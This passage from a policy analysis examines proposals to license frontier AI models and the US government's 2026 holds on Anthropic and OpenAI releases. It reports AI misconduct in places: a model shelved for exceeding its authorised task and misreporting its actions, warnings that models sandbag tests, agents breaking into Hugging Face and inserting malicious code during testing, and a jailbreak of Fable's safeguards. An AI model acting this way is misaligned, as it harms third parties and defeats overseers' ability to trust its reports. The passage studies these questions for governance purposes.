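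### Safety cases and licences

Several national proposals go further than Oldham and make the company prove that its model is safe. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear plant builders and operators have to produce them. For the hacking model, the company might claim that releasing the model would not give criminals meaningful help. It would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the model refuses most harmful requests, that filters catch most of the rest and that staff quickly close suspicious accounts. It would attach test results for each. A reviewer can challenge any step in the argument, which is harder to do with test scores alone.

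Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing such reviews gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a safety case before each one, and eventually need approval to begin. The safety case would set out the expected capabilities and risks, the company's security and its plans for testing. If regulators were not satisfied that the risks were low enough, the training should not go ahead. Regulators would conduct another review before release and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or additional training. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) likewise proposes requiring approval before large-scale training and again before deployment.

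A safety case written before training cannot use tests of the model itself. A company can show that its security is good, that it will test the model at set stages and that it will stop if certain results appear, but not that the finished model will be unable to hack a bank. Approval before training is therefore mostly approval of the company's preparations, and the finished model has to be assessed at the checkpoint before release.

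To enforce the scheme, Belfield would bar companies that refused to take part from accumulating the large numbers of advanced chips that frontier training requires. This could be more effective than a fine because it would prevent the training instead of punishing it afterwards. It works only while frontier models need enormous concentrations of chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for the whole scheme.

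ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants a federal regulator with more extensive powers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* divides permission into three licences:

- **A training licence** for models above 10²⁵ operations. Applicants must present detailed plans for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures.
- **A compute licence** for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They must track their hardware and identify their customers.
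- **An application licence** for products built on a licensed model. Developers must declare the purpose and the sector. Approval is automatic if the product is substantially similar to one that already has a licence and adds no significant capability.

The threshold for data centres is low. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a data centre with about 100 of them would need a licence. Such a data centre would have to run without interruption for more than three years to train a single model with 10²⁵ operations. The low threshold would help to catch developers that split a training run among several sites, but it would also bring many universities and ordinary companies into the licensing system.

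A separate AI Security Board could order the shutdown of any dangerous model, and some capabilities would be illegal even in small models without a licence. AI systems would not be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments or improve other AI systems. The ban on AI improving AI would outlaw much of how the leading laboratories already work. Another ban forbids systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which is a drafting error. ControlAI must have intended to require a safety case, but a regulator following the wording would license only systems that lacked one.

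Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused to take part or withheld information could not deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not, however, set a result that a model must achieve in the tests.

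### The federal frameworks of 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. OpenAI asked for much less in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Developers would have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend precautions but could not approve or block a release.

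CAISI might advise our company to offer the hacking model only to vetted security firms. The company could decline, but it would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a new institution should build expertise before taking on more responsibilities, and that safety should not depend on a "single institutional gatekeeper". This argument has some merit as long as experts have not agreed on a standard for approval.

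Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and published by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement's strength depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. If companies release six models in the time CAISI takes to evaluate three, the other three can be released without an evaluation. Khan also notes that OpenAI never defines "severe risk" and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. She suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the government might work faster and more independently than the private assessors OpenAI wants to encourage.

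Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) argues that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it offers this as a set of options, not a single recommendation. In the main option, a government agency could act if it identified any of these violations:

- the developer did not complete and publish the required safety documents or independent evaluation;
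- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Khan describes this as a regime in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail. That is the aim, but the remedies are poorly suited to a first dangerous release. A developer would publish its test results when it deployed a model, but its broader risk report, which the outside evaluator reviews, would be due only every six months. If our company released the hacking model soon after one report, the evaluator might not publish a judgement on it until months later.

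Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. One is to make it sue for any remedy, with faster or provisional action if a catastrophe is imminent. Another is to bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. The second restriction would prevent officials from punishing a company they dislike, but they also couldn't act if government scientists found a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed. It would also make the choice of evaluator extremely important, so Anthropic proposes rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

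The framework is more cautious about regulation than the essay that accompanied it. In the essay, Amodei worried that policymakers' early actions were "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress", but under the framework they could begin with a lighter approach and revisit it as models improve. Both companies' proposals would make some outside assessment compulsory, and Governor Newsom asked California's agencies in September 2026 whether to do this. An assessment alone does not give a government the power to stop a release.

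In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a third plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The regulator would consider what companies have shown to be feasible but could demand more. For example, it could require identity checks for the hacking model even if no company had ever used them, which Oldham's commission could not do through a delay order.

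ARI does not require official permission for each release. Each developer would write into its framework the conditions under which it must stop developing or deploying a model, and the framework would have to meet the federal standards. If the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, ARI's default is to halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. Uncertainty therefore counts against the company, much as it does with a safety case. ARI leaves open who can declare a dispute, which matters because an examiner who could do so alone would effectively have a veto.

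Senior officials could order an immediate halt or recall a model from service if it posed dangers that the standards did not anticipate. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during a fast court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court should uphold the order only if there is substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Inaction by either the government or the court would therefore favour the company, as it does in Oldham's measure.

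| Proposal | Can the government stop a release? | Required finding | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldham, frontier measure | Yes, usually for up to 180 days | All four findings, including better practices at a certified rival | Release goes ahead |
| Ramarao | Yes | Any one of four broad grounds, if the company is certified | Company waits |
| Belfield | Yes, and it can stop training | The company has not shown that risks are low enough | Company waits |
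| ControlAI | Yes, and it can stop training | Unmet safety requirements or a prohibited capability | Company waits for its licence |
| OpenAI | No | None | Release goes ahead |
| Anthropic, main option | Yes, but mainly the developer's later models | One of the four listed violations | Release goes ahead |
| ARI | Yes, in an emergency | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, for a court to uphold the order | Release goes ahead |

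The three federal frameworks also differ on models that a company uses internally but has not released. OpenAI would require an evaluation before public release, so a company could use a model internally for months before that evaluation, although periodic outside assessments would cover highly capable internal models. Anthropic would require developers to discuss internal models in their risk reports if those models are substantially riskier than the ones they sell. ARI counts internal use as deployment, so its standards and examinations would apply from the start of that use, and officials could order a company to stop using a model it has not yet released.

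## How the US government held back AI models in 2026

In June 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing proposals for a federal law, the Trump administration held back both companies' newest models without such a law. It issued an export control order against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI. These interventions are the closest the United States has come to pre-approval of frontier AI.

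### The executive order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with these steps:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking abilities.
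2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. The law firm King & Spalding instead describes them as coming before public release. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

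The order does not require officials to approve anything when the 30 days end. It also specifies that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit. This protection is limited, because another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. An essay in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing legal power or a new act of Congress. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department relied on a power it said it already had.

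### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government.

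On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even a foreign employee in its own offices. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw.

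Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something it could previously do freely. The department often sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

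Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had apparently never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised in three published opinions that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not yet have that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But the regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the letter covered foreigners from every country.

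The decision involved few people outside the department. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications receive, and that it did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call", and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. He said CAISI, the department's testing body, does such assessments. In S&P Global's account, he did not describe any test that CAISI had run before the letter went out.

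The administration also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been unwilling to address the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

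After the withdrawal, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the Amazon method gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, though Fable might still have had a worse flaw that nobody had found. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

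On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests.

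A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to raise a basic objection like this one. The customer was also unlikely to get a ruling in time, because few lawsuits reach one in 18 days.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

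Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

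OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared their names with the government. In OpenAI's own tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself, which kept it below the company's "Critical" level for hacking. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

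According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review made the model safer or only delayed its release. OpenAI complied with the procedure but objected to it, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

The White House offices cited no legal power, so OpenAI had no order to appeal. It could in theory have refused the request, but it had good reason to treat it as an instruction. Its main competitor's best models had been offline for two weeks, and Kessler later told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

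### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the records and then sued for them. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described as revealing the framework only "very partly".

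On 30 October officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, among them. The officials cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents. They refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

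The most important terms are not public: what a model must do to pass, how long officials may take and whether a developer can contest the result. Adam Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that outsiders also do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's institute helped to test Fable 5 before its launch.

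The government has good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide what it can do, and the test might teach attackers something. These reasons do not justify hiding the deadlines or the appeals process, which would be useless to a hacker.

### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps do, because they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. The action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is left-leaning, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

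Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries that officials could abuse this power. In one hypothetical case, officials secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. In another, the president holds back one company's model but lets through a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

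After reports that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop*, 2026).

The official was right about the wording of the executive order, and OpenAI broke no law by launching when it did. But the statement does not fit Anthropic's case. For 18 days Anthropic literally needed a government licence, and it would have risked criminal prosecution by ignoring the requirement. "Licensing" is therefore an accurate word for Anthropic's case and a fair description of the pressure on OpenAI. It is unclear whether the word fits the system since August, because without the framework outsiders cannot tell whether later models needed anyone's consent.

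### The accord and the cryptography request

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

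In December the White House added dates to the accord. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the minimum standards. So the auditors will start work up to a month before they have a common standard to audit against, and each company may decide the scope of its audit in the meantime. Even so, the accord should bring auditors into these companies about a year before Illinois law requires any developer to hire one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

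In early December the government reportedly tried to hold back research as well as products. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They replied on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

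The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. A pause by two American companies would leave everyone else free to find the same weaknesses, and would slow the search for replacements.

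### What a written procedure would have changed

The emergency procedure in Oldham's frontier measure would not have applied to the federal government, but it makes a useful comparison:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Emergency order under Oldham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Export control law | None cited | The measure itself |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Two White House offices, with the commerce secretary involved | Seven-member commission |
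| Ground | Risk of access by foreign military intelligence | "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source | Substantial evidence of imminent catastrophic harm, loss of control or evasion of safety controls |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days | 14 days, or up to 60 more after a hearing |
| Challenge in court | Possible, on narrow grounds | No order to challenge | Hearing within 72 hours |

Fable 5 would probably have stayed online under Oldham's rules, because a method that exposes flaws weaker models can also find is not substantial evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Keeping it online would have been the better outcome if Anthropic's tests were right. But if the government knew of a worse danger that it could not reveal, Oldham's standard might have left the public exposed, unless a judge could examine the evidence in private.

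Speed is the best argument for informal power. Lutnick acted three days after the launch, when Congress had passed no law on frontier models and the new framework did not yet exist. But government testers had spent weeks with Fable before the launch, and no rule required them to reach a decision. Anthropic therefore launched without knowing whether officials objected, and they objected once hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. A procedure with a deadline before release would have raised the dispute earlier, when a delay would have been much less disruptive.

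Such a procedure also needs a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and in June none existed. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score very low on the first measure. An official bound by this scale would have to explain why a low score justified a withdrawal. But developers have an interest in lenient scoring, so they should not decide what score is high enough to stop a release.

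Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the export order was part of the same dispute. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later weaken that suspicion, but published reasons would have weakened it more. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

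Informal power can also be too weak. OpenAI accepted limits in June, just after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor. In December, neither company publicly agreed to the pause that the NSA reportedly wanted. If the weaknesses in cryptography are as serious as the agency seems to believe, the public's protection depends on what two companies are willing to do. Even if the weaknesses are less serious, the companies have to weigh the risk that refusing will bring another letter from the Commerce Department.

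## Whether approval would reduce risk

In June 2026 the federal government held back two companies' models for 18 and 13 days, but there is no public evidence that this made anyone safer. An approval rule reduces risk, at an acceptable price, only if five things are true:

1. Testers can find a model's dangers before its release.
2. A board can judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.
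3. Developers use a delay to fix the problem.
4. Nobody else supplies what the board holds back.
5. The harm avoided is greater than the benefit lost.

Approval prevents harm only if all of the first four hold. If each holds in 70% of dangerous cases, independently of the others, approval prevents the harm in only about 24% of those cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). So a rule can achieve much less than its supporters expect even if they are mostly right about every step.

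### Finding dangers before release

The strongest evidence that testers can find dangers in time comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing how well models can hack. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find.

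According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the network had separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. The model had to gain administrative control of the research section, and AISI gave it that goal and nothing else. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results for three OpenAI models:

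| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed all 12 times less than 5% of the time.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release, which shows that outsiders with a good test ready can find a serious ability within days. Preparing the test takes far longer. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test network to last "for a lot longer". A board would have to start building its next test well before the current one stopped being difficult.

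It is also hard to estimate risk from these results. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a larger budget or a skilled human partner might have made the models more successful. A board would have learned that the models can break into a fairly well-protected network, but not how much damage criminals could do with the version on sale.

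Other tests gave similar results. The evaluation company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

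Tests can reveal bad behaviour as well as dangerous skills. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in September. The company had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

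OpenAI stopped the launch itself, which developers can cite as evidence that they don't need an oversight board. Advocates of a board can reply that OpenAI also set the standard for release and could have lowered it. The case supports both points, but it is better evidence about testing than about self-restraint, because outsiders don't know how often companies release a model after a similar result.

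Some dangers appear only after users add something to a model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished the task. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the weaker models caught up when given a cheap harness, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work. A board that had tested those models without the harness would have underestimated them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) draws the same conclusion, though the firm sells cybersecurity services and benefits from concern about attacks.

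A model may also hide what it can do. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, warn that models may "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, when they detect a test. Their statistical analysis of 192 models could detect simple forms of sandbagging, but a more capable model might use subtler ones.

A check before release comes too late to prevent harm that occurs during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. To prevent such harm, a board would have to approve the testing conditions, including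 the developer's measures to isolate the model from the internet.

Testers can find many dangers that they know to look for. They are less reliable at finding dangers that depend on extra software or that nobody has imagined. Time is also a problem. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report 2025 that developers were deploying models "faster than their risks can be evaluated".

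### Judging whether safeguards are enough

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model "Critical" for hacking but considered the safeguards sufficient for release. A board would have had to decide whether they were sufficient, and experts often disagree about such questions.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured a related kind of disagreement with a test called TASTE. Experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals and scored them, then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The final test kept only judgements in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. An experienced researcher would match the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and guessing would match them 50% of the time.

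If each member of a seven-member board were right 77% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 95% of the time. If each were right only 60% of the time, a majority would be right about 71% of the time. This favors a board over a single official, but real members would read the same documents and hear the same witnesses, so they would often make the same mistakes.

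In one respect, TASTE also makes a future board look more reliable than it would be, because the researchers could leave out the pairs they felt unsure about, whereas a board has to decide the difficult cases too. Baig and colleagues also measured how much experts agreed about the merits of research proposals, and experts can agree and still be wrong. Judging whether a filter will stop criminals is a different task, and may be easier because testers can attack the filter and count how often they succeed.

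Comparing two options is usually easier than deciding whether one of them is good enough. The comparison with certified rivals in Oldham's frontier measure therefore has an advantage over Ramarao's test of "unacceptable" risk, for which no agreed level exists. But the comparison can lead to a worse decision if every company's safeguards are inadequate.

Developers also doubt that a government body could hire people able to make these judgements. A legal cap keeps most US federal salaries below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies regularly advertise research jobs at $300,000 or more, before any shares. Oldham's commission could have paid more. If five companies had paid the maximum fee, its income would have been $100 million, and employing 100 technical staff at $400,000 each would have taken $40 million of that. The small number of qualified people would have been a bigger obstacle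 than money, and many of them already work for the companies under review or hold shares in them.

AISI shows that a government can assemble a capable team, at least with outside help. But AISI only tests models and gives advice. An approval board would also need lawyers, investigators and people to write decisions that could survive an appeal, and it would need them for every application.

Better methods could reduce this work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several individual safety benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. A board could also let AI propose tests while people judge the results, but it could not safely leave the final judgement to a model made by a company it oversees.

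Given these limits, OpenAI prefers to keep the government's role advisory until it has more expertise. Advocates of pre-approval can reply that an agency learns to make decisions partly by making them, and that companies already make the same uncertain judgements while having more to gain from a favourable answer than an agency does. This reply is fair, but it supports starting the board on narrow questions, such as whether testers can defeat a particular safeguard, rather than on whether a release is in the public interest.

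### Using the delay

The best-documented delay of a frontier model was voluntary. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra to expand its safety tests. It also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model 27 days later, on 3 September, and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

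In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it compares two different models, so it does not show how much the extra weeks of delay contributed. Even with a 91.5% chance of refusal each time, a user who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by monitoring accounts and making the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk.

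A compulsory delay might produce less cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that while OpenAI paused work in August, Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. A company that thinks a board is wrong may spend the delay preparing an appeal. Yet when the government's export controls kept Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic trained a new filter even though it disputed the danger. A company that cannot sell a product has a strong reason to satisfy the authority blocking the sale.

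This incentive depends on the terms of the delay. Under Oldham's 30-day deadline for responding to a fix, finishing the work early could have led to an earlier release. A fixed waiting period would not reward early work. Some faults also can't be repaired quickly. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the cancellation. That suggests a refusal can delay a leading developer by weeks rather than years when other models are already in development.

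Meanwhile, the rest of the industry moves on. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of leading models, the length of task they complete half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If that pace continues, the horizon grows over a delay of d days by a factor of:

growth = 2^(d/110)

The table applies this to the main waiting periods in the California measures, starting from a horizon of 20 hours.

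| Delay | Growth | A 20-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days (notice under Oldham's frontier measure) | 1.3-fold | 27 hours |
| 90 days (decision under Ramarao's measure) | 1.8-fold | 35 hours |
| 180 days (longest delay order under Oldham's frontier measure) | 3.1-fold | 62 hours |

Companies also release models faster than these procedures allow for. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. If each had needed a 45-day review, a board would often have been reviewing three or four Google models at once. With 90-day reviews, it would have had about seven, in addition to any from other companies. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support approval in principle but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for a technology that changes this quickly.

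These figures do not show that a model becomes three times as dangerous after 180 days, or that a delay fails to reduce risk. METR tests models mostly on software tasks, and its trend describes the industry's best models, not the one waiting for approval, which keeps the abilities it had when the company applied. Some of Google's releases may have been too minor to need review, and under Oldham's measure a certified company would have waited only 14 days.

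The calculation matters more for how a review is designed than for whether to have one. A board that takes six months will be judging a model well behind the newest ones, with tests that may already be too easy. The company will also lose more customers the longer it waits, which gives it more reason both to fix the problem and to fight the decision. Since OpenAI's own delay lasted 27 days, a review of a few weeks, extended only for a named problem, would probably keep most of the safety benefit with much less harm from delay.

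### Substitutes, rivals and relocation

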